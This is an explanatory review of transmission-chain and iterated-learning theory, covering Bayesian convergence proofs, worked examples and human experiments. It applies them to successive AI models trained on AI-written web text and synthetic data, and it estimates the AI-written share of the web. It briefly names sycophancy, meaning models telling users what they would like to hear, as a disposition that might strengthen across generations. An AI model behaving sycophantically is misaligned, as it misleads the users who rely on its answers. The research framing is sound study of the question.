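# Iterated learning and transmission chains as models of change across AI generations

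## What a transmission chain is and how AI models come to form one

A transmission chain is a sequence of participants in which each one learns from, or reproduces, what the previous one produced. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used such chains to study memory in his 1932 book *Remembering*. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Bartlett asked a participant to study a story or an image and then reproduce it from memory. The next participant studied that reproduction instead of the original and did the same. Bartlett wanted to know how errors of recall changed the material as it passed from person to person. People left things out and added things that were not in the original.

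Researchers on the evolution of language rediscovered the method in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Simon Kirby, the best known of them, used computer simulations to study what happens to a language when speakers repeatedly learn and reproduce it. This process is called iterated learning, which means acquiring a behaviour by observing someone who acquired it in the same way. A child who learns English from parents who learned it from their own parents is an example, and so is a young songbird that copies an adult's song. A learner can learn from several others, as a child does by hearing many speakers. The transmission chain, in which each learner has one predecessor, is the simplest arrangement and the most studied.

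### One generation of a chain

In each link of the chain, or generation, a learner observes some data, infers from them how the behaviour works, and then produces behaviour that becomes the data for the next learner. Suppose, for example, that nearly every verb in an invented language forms the past tense with the same ending, but one rare verb is irregular. A new speaker hears some past-tense verbs, works out a way to form them, and then speaks. The next speaker learns from that speech.

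No speaker hears the whole language, and the limit on how much data passes from one generation to the next is called the bottleneck. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives the probability that a form is absent from a sample of M words as (1 − p)^M, where p is the form's share of the language. If the irregular verb accounts for one past-tense form in a thousand, and the new speaker hears a thousand past-tense forms, there is a 37% chance that none of them is the irregular one. With five thousand forms, the chance falls below 1%.

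A speaker who has missed the irregular form will still eventually have to use the verb. What the speaker has heard is consistent both with the regular ending and with this verb being an exception, so the choice depends on the speaker's prior. A learner's prior, also called its inductive bias, is everything that makes it favour some hypotheses before it sees the data passed down the chain. If the speaker's prior favours general rules, the speaker adds the regular ending, the next speaker hears only that form, and the irregular form disappears from the language.

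A tighter bottleneck leaves more such decisions to the prior. The seed, meaning the data or trait put in at the start of the chain, enters only once, while the prior acts in every generation. This is the intuition behind the mathematical result that long chains converge to outcomes reflecting the learners' prior. Production can also add biases. People speak to be understood, and the Open Encyclopedia attributes some of the structure of natural languages to that pressure, in addition to the pressure to be easy to learn.

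### How a language model acquires its behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a developer trains the network to predict the next token across a vast collection of text, much of it scraped from the web. Training lowers the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the patterns in the text.

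Riis proves that a learner that minimises this quantity recovers the next-token probabilities of the public text exactly if it can represent them, and otherwise reaches the closest approximation it can represent. If earlier models have altered the text, a later model therefore trains towards the altered version, though real training gets only as close to this target as the network and the optimisation allow. Riis's other exact results are less general. They concern n-gram models, which predict from only the last few words, and Riis does not claim that modern networks obey the same dynamics.

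A pretrained model is good at continuing documents but much less reliable at answering questions, so developers train it further in stages collectively called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning applies the prediction objective to a far smaller set of examples that show the desired kind of response. In preference training, a person or another model judges which of several responses is better, and training moves the model towards the preferred kind. One common method first trains a separate reward model on these judgements. Another, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a reward model. Any of these stages may affect a model's dispositions, which are its stable behavioural tendencies, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear.

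In Bartlett's chains, every participant was a new person who had only the previous person's version to work from. AI developers can choose whether each model starts afresh or from its predecessor, so work on AI models must distinguish two types of chain, which theories of human chains don't need to do. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) build both types in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. In a reinitialised chain, every generation starts from the same original weights, so only the data carry anything forward. In a continual chain, each model starts from its predecessor's weights and directly inherits what the predecessor learned, whatever the new data contain.

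### How one model's behaviour reaches a successor

The most visible route from one model to the next is the open web. Riis describes a loop in which models write drafts, people choose what to publish, and systems that rank, moderate and remove duplicates determine what stays in view. Some of what remains becomes training data. Each of these filters is a form of selection, which Bartlett's procedure lacked because each participant simply received the previous participant's reproduction. Much of the raw material for training comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web roughly once a month. Developers use filtered text from this archive to train the most widely used language models (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*).

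Text written by several companies' models ends up on the same web, so a model that trains on it has many predecessors at once, including many humans. Most theory and most experiments assume that learners all share the same biases, and the Open Encyclopedia lists mixed communities among the field's open questions. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) raise a related question about model collapse, the loss of variety and quality in models trained repeatedly on model-written text. It is unclear whether collapse occurs only when a line of models trains on its own output or also when unrelated models train on one another's.

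Dolezal and colleagues expect web text to influence pretraining but to have little effect on post-training, where developers mostly use newly generated data. Developers often use earlier models to generate this data, however, and Roe and colleagues describe several ways this happens. Developers fine-tune on synthetic examples, which are responses an existing model wrote for the purpose. They also use earlier models to write the candidate responses for preference training and to judge them. A model used as a judge may contribute just its choices about which text is better, without writing any text. A rival can do something similar without permission by collecting a model's responses in bulk and fine-tuning on them. These deliberate routes are narrower and more controlled than the web because the developer picks the model, the prompts and the number of examples, and so sets the bottleneck directly.

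A model can also influence its successors through what people write about it. Users post complaints and praise, journalists report on odd conversations, and researchers publish findings about how models behave. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), is a mild example. It lists words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", and includes a sample paragraph in the style of a chatbot. A future model that trains on the essay will take in a description of its predecessors, written by people who had observed them. The human author is then a link in the chain, with their own prior about what AI systems are like. Tools that detect AI-written text cannot measure this route, because they correctly classify such an essay as human writing.

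### How much of the web AI models have written

Estimates of the volume of published AI text depend on what researchers count. To measure new material, Dolezal and colleagues sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive, a digital library, first captured between August 2022 and May 2025. They took the longest paragraph from each page, dropped pages where it had fewer than 100 words, and ran the rest through a commercial detector, Pangram v3. By mid-2025, it classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The team chose the detector after it made no errors on test passages longer than 50 words, but the length test used only 20 AI-written and 20 human-written samples in each length band, and the team did not correct the 35% figure for detector errors.

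Other counts of new material are higher. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's estimate that the AI-generated share of new online articles was 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% in the second year, and has stayed around 50% since January 2025.

For a model that trains on the accumulated web, the more relevant figure is the AI-written share of all pages, old and new. Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English-language pages from a Common Crawl snapshot of July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, which agrees with Dolezal and colleagues. The Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot carry a date and that these are not a random selection, so the agreement is weaker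 support than it seems.

The newest and largest estimate, from October 2026, is more than twice as high. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that AI had generated or edited text on 23.6% of pages in the last snapshot (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. Among pages wholly in English, the share was 32.8%.

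Their main advance is to treat the detector as a faulty instrument and correct for its faults. Two numbers describe such an instrument: its sensitivity, the chance that it flags a page AI did write, and its false-positive rate, the chance that it flags a page AI did not write. With one detector, the flagged share f and the true share θ are related by

f = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate,

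which gives

θ = (f − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Their main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text to find. It caught about 72.5% of the AI-written English in suitable test collections. If it flagged 25% of a set of pages, the formula would put the true share of AI-written pages at about 30%. The full model makes this correction jointly for two detectors and many types of page, and its result accounts for the uncertainty about the error rates.

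The narrow interval around 23.6% nevertheless depends on the assumption that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then held steady. Visokay and colleagues have to assume something about error rates because, once AI text is common, a rise in flags can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and web pages have no labels to tell the two apart. Under their assumption, most variants of the model give between 22.3% and 24.2%. With no shift, the estimate rises to 27.7%, though this version fits the data much worse. When they let the false-positive rate vary over time in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. The estimate also depends heavily on the main detector. The second detector provides only a limited check, since it flagged just 8% to 13% of the recent pages that the main one flagged.

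Bestvater and colleagues used the same detector on the same archive but estimated 10% of English pages, compared with 32.8% for Visokay and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the choice of pages and part from the correction for missed AI text. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, and they calculate that without this filter the detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures. Pew's 10% lies below that range, although they describe the range as bracketing it, so some of the difference remains unexplained. A cautious reading is that between a tenth and a third of English web pages now contain AI-written text, and that the share is rising on either measure.

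The share of AI text in a training set may differ from these crawl estimates. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for the most heavily linked domains and about 6% for .edu and .gov sites, so a developer who favours such sources would collect less AI text than the average suggests. But long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text, so the share would be higher if measured in words rather than pages. The crawl also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login.

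The counts measure text and don't show whether dispositions are passed on with it. Dolezal and colleagues' data contain a hint that something like temperament is. The AI-written sites scored 0.70 for positive sentiment and the others 0.34, so later models will train on text with their predecessors' positive tone. Roe and colleagues ask what happens when a model with a tendency such as sycophancy supplies the training data for the next one, and whether the tendency grows stronger. Theorists of iterated learning already have a general account of such sequences, in which the long-run outcome depends on what the learners bring to the data. Does that account predict what happens to dispositions when they pass between AI models through published text, data that developers generate, and people's writing about the models?

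## How a learner's prior shapes the outcome of a chain

The best-known theorem about transmission chains concerns Bayesian learners who share a prior. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved that if each learner chooses a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, the chance of a learner choosing a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability as the chain grows, whatever the seed. If learners instead choose the most probable hypothesis, the same prior can have no effect on the outcome, or a much larger one. If the theorem held for AI models, the tendencies that every model brings to its training would matter more in the long run than the first model's behaviour.

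### The chain as a Markov chain

In this theory, a hypothesis is a complete account of how the behaviour works, and the usual example is a language. Griffiths and Kalish describe each learner by two procedures. The learning algorithm sets the probability that the learner picks hypothesis h after seeing data d, and the production algorithm sets the probability P(d | h) that a learner who holds h produces d.

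A learner sees only what the predecessor produced, so earlier events in the chain can affect the learner only through the predecessor's hypothesis. A sequence in which the next state depends on the current state alone is a Markov chain, and standard results about Markov chains then apply. To get the probability that hypothesis g gives way to hypothesis h in one generation, add up all the data that could pass between the two learners:

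Q(h | g) = Σ_d P(learner picks h | d) × P(d | g).

The stationary distribution is the set of probabilities over hypotheses that one more generation leaves unchanged. With two languages it is easy to find. Let q12 be the probability that a learner picks language 1 when the predecessor spoke language 2, and q21 the probability of the opposite change. Imagine a great many chains running side by side, with a share θ1 of them at language 1. That share stays constant when as many chains leave language 1 as enter it, so θ1 × q21 = (1 − θ1) × q12, which gives

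θ1 = q12 / (q12 + q21).

A language's long-run share thus depends on how readily learners slip into it compared with how readily they slip out.

A chain reaches its stationary distribution from every seed only if it is ergodic, meaning that learners can get from any hypothesis to any other in some number of generations and the chain does not alternate between hypotheses in a fixed cycle. Chains usually fail this condition because they have sinks, which are hypotheses that no later learner abandons. For example, if two languages differ on every item and their speakers never make mistakes, both languages are sinks, and a chain seeded with either one stays there permanently.

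### Why samplers return to their prior

Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners follow Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data, its posterior probability:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

P(h) is the prior probability of h, and P(d) is the overall probability of the data, averaged over all hypotheses: P(d) = Σ_g P(d | g) × P(g). The prior gives each hypothesis a single number, which Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading as a measure of how much evidence a learner would need before adopting that hypothesis. The prior includes the effects of memory limits, experience in other domains and the biases of a general-purpose learning algorithm, so it need not be innate or specific to language.

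Bayes' rule gives a learner a probability for each hypothesis, but the learner still has to choose one. A sampler picks each hypothesis with its posterior probability, so it picks a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.7 70% of the time. Psychologists have often observed people matching their choices to probabilities in this way, which is one reason Griffiths and Kalish give for studying samplers.

The proof starts by supposing that the previous learner's hypothesis follows the prior, and asks what the next learner will pick. Summing over every hypothesis g the previous learner might hold and all the data d that g might produce gives

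P(next learner picks h) = Σ_g Σ_d P(h | d) × P(d | g) × P(g).

The factor P(h | d) does not depend on g, so the sum over g can move inside:

= Σ_d P(h | d) × [Σ_g P(d | g) × P(g)].

The expression in brackets is the definition of P(d):

= Σ_d P(h | d) × P(d).

Because the learner is a sampler, P(h | d) is the posterior, and Bayes' rule supplies its value:

= Σ_d [P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)] × P(d).

P(d) cancels, and P(h) does not depend on d:

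= P(h) × Σ_d P(d | h).

The probabilities of all the data that a speaker who holds h might produce add up to 1, so the last sum equals 1 and only P(h) remains. One generation of learning therefore leaves the prior unchanged, which makes it a stationary distribution of the chain. If the chain is ergodic, this is its only stationary distribution, and the chain converges to it from any seed.

This derivation holds for any amount of data and however similar the hypotheses are. For samplers, the width of the bottleneck therefore does not affect the final distribution. The distribution of the data also converges. In the long run, learners produce data as if each had drawn a hypothesis directly from the prior and generated data from it.

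A chain that has converged to the prior keeps switching between hypotheses rather than settling on the one with the highest prior probability. For example, if there are two languages and the prior gives language 1 a probability of 0.6, about 60% of long chains will be at language 1 in any given generation.

Griffiths and Kalish also derive the result from Gibbs sampling, a method for drawing random samples from complicated distributions. It draws one variable at a time, using its probabilities given the current values of the others, and repeats the cycle until the draws follow the joint distribution. If the variables are a hypothesis and some data, with joint probability P(d | h) × P(h), a Gibbs sampler draws a hypothesis given the data, then new data given that hypothesis, and so on. A chain of learners who sample their hypotheses goes through the same steps, with a new learner carrying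 out each cycle. The pairs of hypothesis and data therefore settle into the joint distribution, in which the hypotheses follow the prior.

Griffiths and Kalish checked the theorem by simulating a small problem from earlier work on language evolution, in which each language pairs four meanings with four possible utterances. They call 4 of the 260 languages compositional because each part of an utterance stands for a part of the meaning. The other 256, the holistic languages, include every possible pairing. Simulated samplers often spoke compositional languages when the prior gave that group half of its weight, and rarely when it gave the group 1%. In both cases the frequencies closely matched the prior. Giving each learner ten items instead of one left the frequencies unchanged, but each language lasted for more generations at a time.

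### Why maximisers behave differently

This was hard to reconcile with earlier simulations, which had repeatedly produced regular, compositional languages when the bottleneck was tight and irregular ones when it was wide. In a shorter, earlier presentation of the proof, *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (2005), Griffiths and Kalish suggested that the learning algorithms in those simulations contained hidden priors in favour of compositional languages. Such priors would explain the regular languages, but not why the amount of data mattered so much.

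Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, traced the effect of the bottleneck to the rule learners use to choose a hypothesis. A maximiser picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, choosing at random if several are tied. This is arguably the more rational policy for someone who wants to speak the predecessor's language, since it gives the best chance of identifying it. It may also be closer to how AI developers train neural networks. Griffiths and Kalish point out that gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of adjusting a network's weights, can be interpreted as a form of maximising.

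The proof fails for maximisers at the step that uses Bayes' rule. A maximiser picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior with probability 1, whether that posterior is 0.51 or 0.99, and picks the others with probability 0 (ties are split equally), so P(d) no longer cancels. How often each hypothesis has the highest posterior then depends on which data the speakers are likely to produce.

Griffiths and Kalish again found a counterpart in statistics, this time between a chain of maximisers and a variant of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. EM fits a model when some of the relevant data are hidden. An analyst sorting points into clusters, for example, needs the clusters to work out which point belongs where, and needs the memberships to locate the clusters. EM alternates between estimating the memberships from the current clusters and choosing the clusters that best suit those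 memberships. The variant, stochastic EM, makes one random draw of the hidden data in each round instead of working with the full set of probabilities. In a chain of maximisers, the speaker's output is the random draw, and the next learner picks the best hypothesis for it.

Unlike ordinary EM, a transmission chain has no observed data to fit, so the prior is the only thing left to maximise. Griffiths and Kalish conclude that the outcomes should cluster approximately around the hypothesis with the highest prior, and scatter more widely when hypotheses change faster between generations. They present this as a rough description, and they knew of no explicit results for the long-run behaviour of stochastic EM when the hypotheses are separate alternatives, as languages are here.

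### One prior, three outcomes

A small example shows how far the two kinds of learner can diverge. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic does not come from the papers.

Suppose there are two languages and two kinds of utterance, A and B. A speaker of language 1 produces A 90% of the time and B by mistake the other 10%. For a speaker of language 2 the rates are reversed, so every utterance is evidence for one language over the other. All learners have a prior of 0.6 for language 1.

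Take samplers who hear one utterance each. After hearing A, a learner gives language 1 a posterior of 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.931. After hearing B, the posterior is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36) = 0.143. The probabilities of a change are then

q12 = 0.1 × 0.931 + 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.222
q21 = 0.9 × 0.069 + 0.1 × 0.857 = 0.148

and the long-run share of language 1 is 0.222 / (0.222 + 0.148) = 0.6, as the theorem requires.

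Maximisers who hear one utterance pick language 1 after A and language 2 after B. They change language only when the predecessor made a mistake, which is equally likely in either direction, so q12 = q21 = 0.1 and each language has a share of 0.5. Any prior for language 1 between 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same result. Above 0.9, a single B no longer outweighs the prior, and every learner picks language 1.

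With two utterances per generation, a learner may hear one A and one B. This pair is equally likely under both languages, so the posterior equals the prior. A sampler picks language 1 in 60% of these cases, and the long-run share of language 1 stays at 0.6. A maximiser picks language 1 every time. A speaker of language 2 produces a mixed pair with probability 0.18 and two As with probability 0.01, so q12 = 0.19. A maximiser learning from a speaker of language 1 picks language 2 only after hearing two Bs, so q21 = 0.01. The long-run share of language 1 is therefore 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.01) = 0.95. It would also be 0.95 with a prior of 0.51, because a maximiser resolves every tie in favour of the language with the higher prior, however small the difference.

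| Utterances per generation | Share of language 1, samplers | Share of language 1, maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

A chain can therefore reproduce, erase or amplify the learners' prior. It amplifies the prior when it favours a hypothesis more strongly than the prior does. The maximisers' results alternate because an odd number of utterances can't produce a tie. With three utterances, the majority always outweighs a prior of 0.6. In this example, the amplification comes entirely from data that favour neither hypothesis.

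Data can be ambiguous without ties when the two languages agree on some items. Griffiths and Kalish give a formula for maximisers who see one item in this case. If half of all items fitted both languages equally well, with the same prior and error rate as above, the share of language 1 would be 0.92 instead of 0.5.

### Weak biases with strong effects

*Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007), a later journal article with the same title as the conference paper by Dowman and colleagues, argues that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong linguistic universals, features that all languages share. This undermines one argument for strong innate constraints on language learning, because a universal feature may result from a mild preference that acted over many generations. It also means that natural selection may be unable to act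 on the strength of an innate bias, because if weak and strong preferences lead to the same languages, people who differ in them will not differ in how they speak.

In the conference paper, Dowman and colleagues showed the size of the effect with a model of languages that put each of four meanings into one of four classes, as a language might put verbs into groups with different endings. A language is fully regular if all its meanings share a class and fully irregular if each has its own. The prior favoured regularity only slightly, making any one fully regular language about 1.7 times as probable as any one fully irregular one. Of the 256 possible languages, 4 are fully regular, and together they had about 2% of the prior probability.

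The learners were maximisers, and speakers chose the wrong class 5% of the time. The fully regular languages' combined long-run share was 58% when each learner saw ten items, 70% with six, and 84% with three. Fully irregular languages had about 8% of the prior but disappeared when each learner saw three items. Dowman and colleagues report that the outcome depended mainly on how the prior ranked the languages, and that the strength of the bias often made no difference.

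Amplification did not remove all irregularity. When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more common than others, the common ones were more often irregular, because frequent forms get through the bottleneck more reliably. The same pattern appears in English, where the ten most common verbs are all irregular in the past tense.

These results make it risky to infer a learner's bias from the outcome of a chain. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* makes the strongest claim, that if Kirby and colleagues are right, the strength of a bias may be unrelated to how strongly it shows up across languages. This doesn't hold for samplers, whose chains reproduce the strength of the bias exactly. Even among maximisers, a tighter bottleneck doesn't always strengthen the favoured language. In the example with two languages, its share fell from 0.95 to 0.5 when learners heard one utterance instead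 of two.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Besides a shared prior, the convergence theorem requires three conditions, which Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009) list in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*: learners know exactly which sources could have produced their data, carry out the Bayesian calculation perfectly, and then sample from the posterior. In the proof, the first condition justifies replacing the bracketed term with P(d), and the other two justify applying Bayes' rule in the next line. Ferdinand and Zuidema regard convergence to the prior as the exception and doubt that human language learning meets the conditions.

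They computed a case with three hypotheses and prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Samplers reproduced these values whether they saw one item or two. Maximisers who saw one item gave each hypothesis a third, so the prior had no effect. Those who saw two amplified the prior, giving shares of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03. The example with two languages showed the same pattern.

Their published table also appears to contain a mistake, which illustrates their argument. The maximisers' numbers are correct if each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.8 to one kind of item and 0.1 to each of two others. But the caption refers to a different set of hypotheses, in which the first gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With that set, a maximiser who saw a single item would always pick the first hypothesis. The prior and the amount of data are the same in both versions, so changing only what the hypotheses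 predict raises the first hypothesis's share of outcomes from one third to 100%.

Even samplers stop mirroring the prior when each generation learns from the pooled output of two or more speakers, because the mixture may match none of the hypotheses that the learners consider. One could reply that such learners have the wrong set of hypotheses, and that a properly rational learner would allow for several speakers. Ferdinand and Zuidema answer that this defence would also rule out the models with maximisers. If learners are supposed to be ideally suited to their surroundings, their prior should equal the frequencies with which they meet each language, and in the long run those frequencies are the stationary distribution. Any model in which the stationary distribution differs from the prior of ideal learners would then contradict itself.

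They prefer to treat Bayes' rule as a description of what learners actually do. On that view, a learner's bias includes the hypotheses it can consider, the data it expects from each and its rule for choosing among them, as well as the prior probabilities P(h). This reading is more useful for predicting a real chain because it identifies what would have to be measured. It also weakens inferences from a chain's outcome back to its learners' prior. A chain that ends away from the prior may consist of maximisers, or of samplers with mistaken ideas about where their data came from. In *An experiment in iterated function learning*, Ferdinand and Zuidema add that people may fall somewhere between sampling and maximising.

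The basic model, like Bartlett's procedure, also leaves out selection. Griffiths and Kalish extend the result to a large population in which each learner copies a randomly chosen member. The shares holding each hypothesis then converge to the same stationary distribution. This extension assumes that speakers of every language are equally likely to pass theirs on. If some kinds of output are more likely to reach learners, the prior is no longer the only influence on the outcome.

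### How fast a chain loses its seed

The speed of convergence depends on how often learners change hypothesis. With two languages, let p be the probability of language 1 in the current generation. In the next generation it is

(1 − q21) × p + q12 × (1 − p).

Subtracting the long-run value θ1 shows that each generation multiplies the remaining gap, p − θ1, by the same number:

λ2 = 1 − q12 − q21.

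This number is λ2, the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which is the table of probabilities of moving from each hypothesis to each other one. The first eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to the stationary distribution. If λ2 is close to 0, the seed's influence disappears almost immediately. If it is close to 1, learners nearly always keep their predecessor's language, and the seed's influence lasts for a long time. With more than two hypotheses the formula is more complicated, but the second eigenvalue still determines how fast the seed's influence fades.

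In the invented example, samplers who hear one utterance have λ2 = 0.63, so the gap between the chain's current distribution and its final one halves about every 1.5 generations. With two utterances, λ2 is 0.78 and halving takes 2.8 generations. With ten, λ2 is 0.998 and halving takes about 330 generations. A chain that starts with language 2 and passes on ten utterances per generation still has a 99% chance of being at language 2 after ten generations, although its final distribution favours language 1.

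Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in their simulations of compositional languages, where more data and fewer errors both slowed convergence. So even for samplers, the amount of data strongly affects any chain of realistic length. A line of ten AI models that each learned from plentiful, informative data could stay close to its seed, and the convergence theorem alone would give a poor forecast of its behaviour.

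Convergence can also be quick when there are many hypotheses. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) cites a model of language change with n possible languages. If every learner in the model gets the same amount of data, learning stops passing on anything new after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than log n.

### Keeping the seed by lengthening the training

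Chazelle and Wang asked how a chain of samplers could avoid this loss. Their answer is to give each learner slightly more data than the last. For a finite set of hypotheses, they prove that every learner in an endless chain keeps the starting hypothesis with probability at least 1 − r if learner t receives

m_t = (4 / D²) × ln(n × t / (r × p))

items, where r is the acceptable risk of loss, n the number of hypotheses and p the prior probability of the starting one. D measures how different the starting hypothesis is from its nearest rival, on a scale from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that never overlap.

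The probability that a learner picks the wrong hypothesis falls exponentially as the amount of data grows. If every learner gets the same amount of data, that probability is small but constant, so a change becomes certain over endless generations. If the amount instead grows with the logarithm of the generation number, the probability of a change falls fast enough that its sum over all generations stays below r.

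In the example with two languages, D² is 0.64. To keep language 2, which has a prior of 0.4, with 95% probability in every generation, the formula gives 29 utterances in the first generation, 44 in the tenth and 58 in the hundredth. These amounts are sufficient, but far fewer utterances can be enough, since ten per generation preserve language 2 with about 99% probability over ten generations. For a chain of known length, a large enough constant amount is enough, and the amount must grow only if the chain has no end.

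The guarantee applies to a chain that starts from a single hypothesis. If the chain starts from a mixture, such as 70% of one language and 30% of another, longer training can keep it among those languages, but Chazelle and Wang note that it cannot ensure that the original proportions stay the same.

Preserving a quantity that varies continuously is also harder, because there is always another value arbitrarily close to the right one. Chazelle and Wang analysed learners who estimate a number from noisy measurements and whose prior is a bell curve around some central value. With a fixed number of measurements m, each generation multiplies the average distance from the prior's centre by

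m / (m + v),

where v is the variance of the measurement noise divided by the variance of the prior. If v is 1 and each learner receives nine measurements, the average estimate moves a tenth of the remaining way towards the prior's centre in every generation. To keep the average near its starting value indefinitely, the amount of data must grow slightly faster than in proportion to the generation number, so the hundredth learner needs more than a hundred times as much as the first.

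Access to older material reduces the amount of data learners need. Chazelle and Wang show that when each learner takes data from a randomly chosen earlier member of the chain instead of the latest one, increasing the data per learner only slightly faster than logarithmically is enough to hold the average in place. Some learners then learn from the original source, or from someone who learned from it directly, so fewer steps separate them from it.

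## What chains of human learners have shown

In most experiments with people, chains change in the direction the convergence proof predicts. Chains with different seeds move towards what the participants find easy, often within ten generations. The best evidence comes from tasks where other studies had already shown what people find easy, because those chains could have contradicted the prediction. Experiments with invented languages also show that the same kind of learner can produce very different outcomes, depending on what happens to the material between learners.

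### Rules that relate two quantities

In *The Wisdom of Individuals* (2009), Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish cite their 2007 experiment as support for the proof. In it, 288 students learned how one quantity depends on another. On each trial, a student saw the width of a blue bar, guessed the height of a second bar, and then saw the correct height. After 50 such trials, the student guessed 50 more heights without feedback, half of them for new widths. Those 50 guesses became the training examples for the next student.

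The students formed 32 chains of nine. Depending on the chain, the first student learned that height rose with width in a straight line, fell in a straight line, followed a U-shaped curve, or had no systematic relation to width. Earlier studies had found that people need the least training to learn rising lines and tend to guess them at first, so the researchers expected the chains to move towards rising lines.

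Twenty-eight of the 32 chains ended with a rising line, usually after a few generations. Eight chains had started with one, so the more informative figure is 20 of the other 24. Three chains ended with a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth student. Several chains also produced falling lines for a generation or more before changing to something else. This pattern fits a prior that gives most of its weight to rising lines and a little to falling ones. It doesn't show whether people are samplers or maximisers, since either kind of learner could produce it. The researchers also wrote that they would need far more data to confirm that the chains had reached their stationary distribution.

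### Chains within one person

A chain of nine generations normally takes nine people. Psychologists can instead run the whole chain with one person by using each answer to determine a later question. The proof also applies in this case, provided the person's prior stays the same throughout.

In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) studied iterated learning with drawings of eight amoebae, whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. A "species" was any four of the amoebae, which gives 70 possible species of six types. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) had found that people learn Type I most easily, then Type II, then Types III to V, with Type VI the hardest.

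In the first experiment, 117 participants saw two members of a species and chose among the 15 species that contained both. The computer then drew two members of the chosen species for a later question. Each participant completed six chains of ten rounds, one seeded with each type. These rounds were mixed with questions that did not depend on earlier answers. In the second experiment, 73 participants saw three members, which left five possible species.

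| Type | What defines the species | Number of species | Estimated prior, two examples | Estimated prior, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature | 6 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| II | Two features | 6 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| III | One feature, with an exception | 24 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| IV | One feature, with an exception | 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| V | One feature, with an exception | 24 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| VI | No two members share more than one feature | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

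Type I came to dominate regardless of the seed, although it would make up only 9% of choices if people picked among the 70 species at random. Chains with two examples settled after two or three rounds, but with three examples the share of Type I was still rising after ten rounds. The theory for samplers predicts this slower convergence.

The observed shares correlated above 0.99 with a Bayesian model's predictions, but Griffiths and colleagues had estimated the model's prior from the same participants' choices. The match therefore shows only that choices made one step at a time add up to the observed course of the chains. The order of difficulty from 1961 is an independent check, and Type VI is an exception to it. People had found Type VI hardest to learn, yet any one species of Type VI had about eight times the estimated prior probability of an average species of Types III to V. Griffiths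 and colleagues suggest that their display made Type VI's symmetry easy to see, since participants had all the options in front of them and nothing to memorise. They also excluded 48 of the 117 participants in the first experiment and 9 of the 73 in the second because those people seemed to be answering at random.

The mix of types gives some evidence that people sample. A maximiser with the estimated prior would never leave Type I after reaching it, because any two members of a Type I species share its defining feature, so a Type I species is always among the options. The participants' chains instead settled into a mixture. But the published shares pool many people's choices, and people who each always gave their own favourite would also produce a mixture.

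A dispute about everyday predictions concerned this problem of pooling. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to make predictions, such as how long a man who is now 39 will live. The typical answers were close to those Bayes' rule would give someone who knew the real distribution of life spans. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei replied that each person might remember only two relevant cases and answer with the smallest value that was still possible. Averaged over many people, such answers would look just as well informed.

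Lewandowsky and colleagues realised that a chain would separate the two accounts. They asked 35 people about eight quantities, including life spans, film takings and pharaohs' reigns, with 20 linked questions on each. If a participant predicted that a man would die at 75, the next question on life spans was about a man whose age the computer had drawn at random between 0 and 75. Someone who relies on two remembered cases soon gets stuck repeating the smaller one, while someone who samples from a full distribution keeps giving varied answers that, over many questions, reproduce the distribution.

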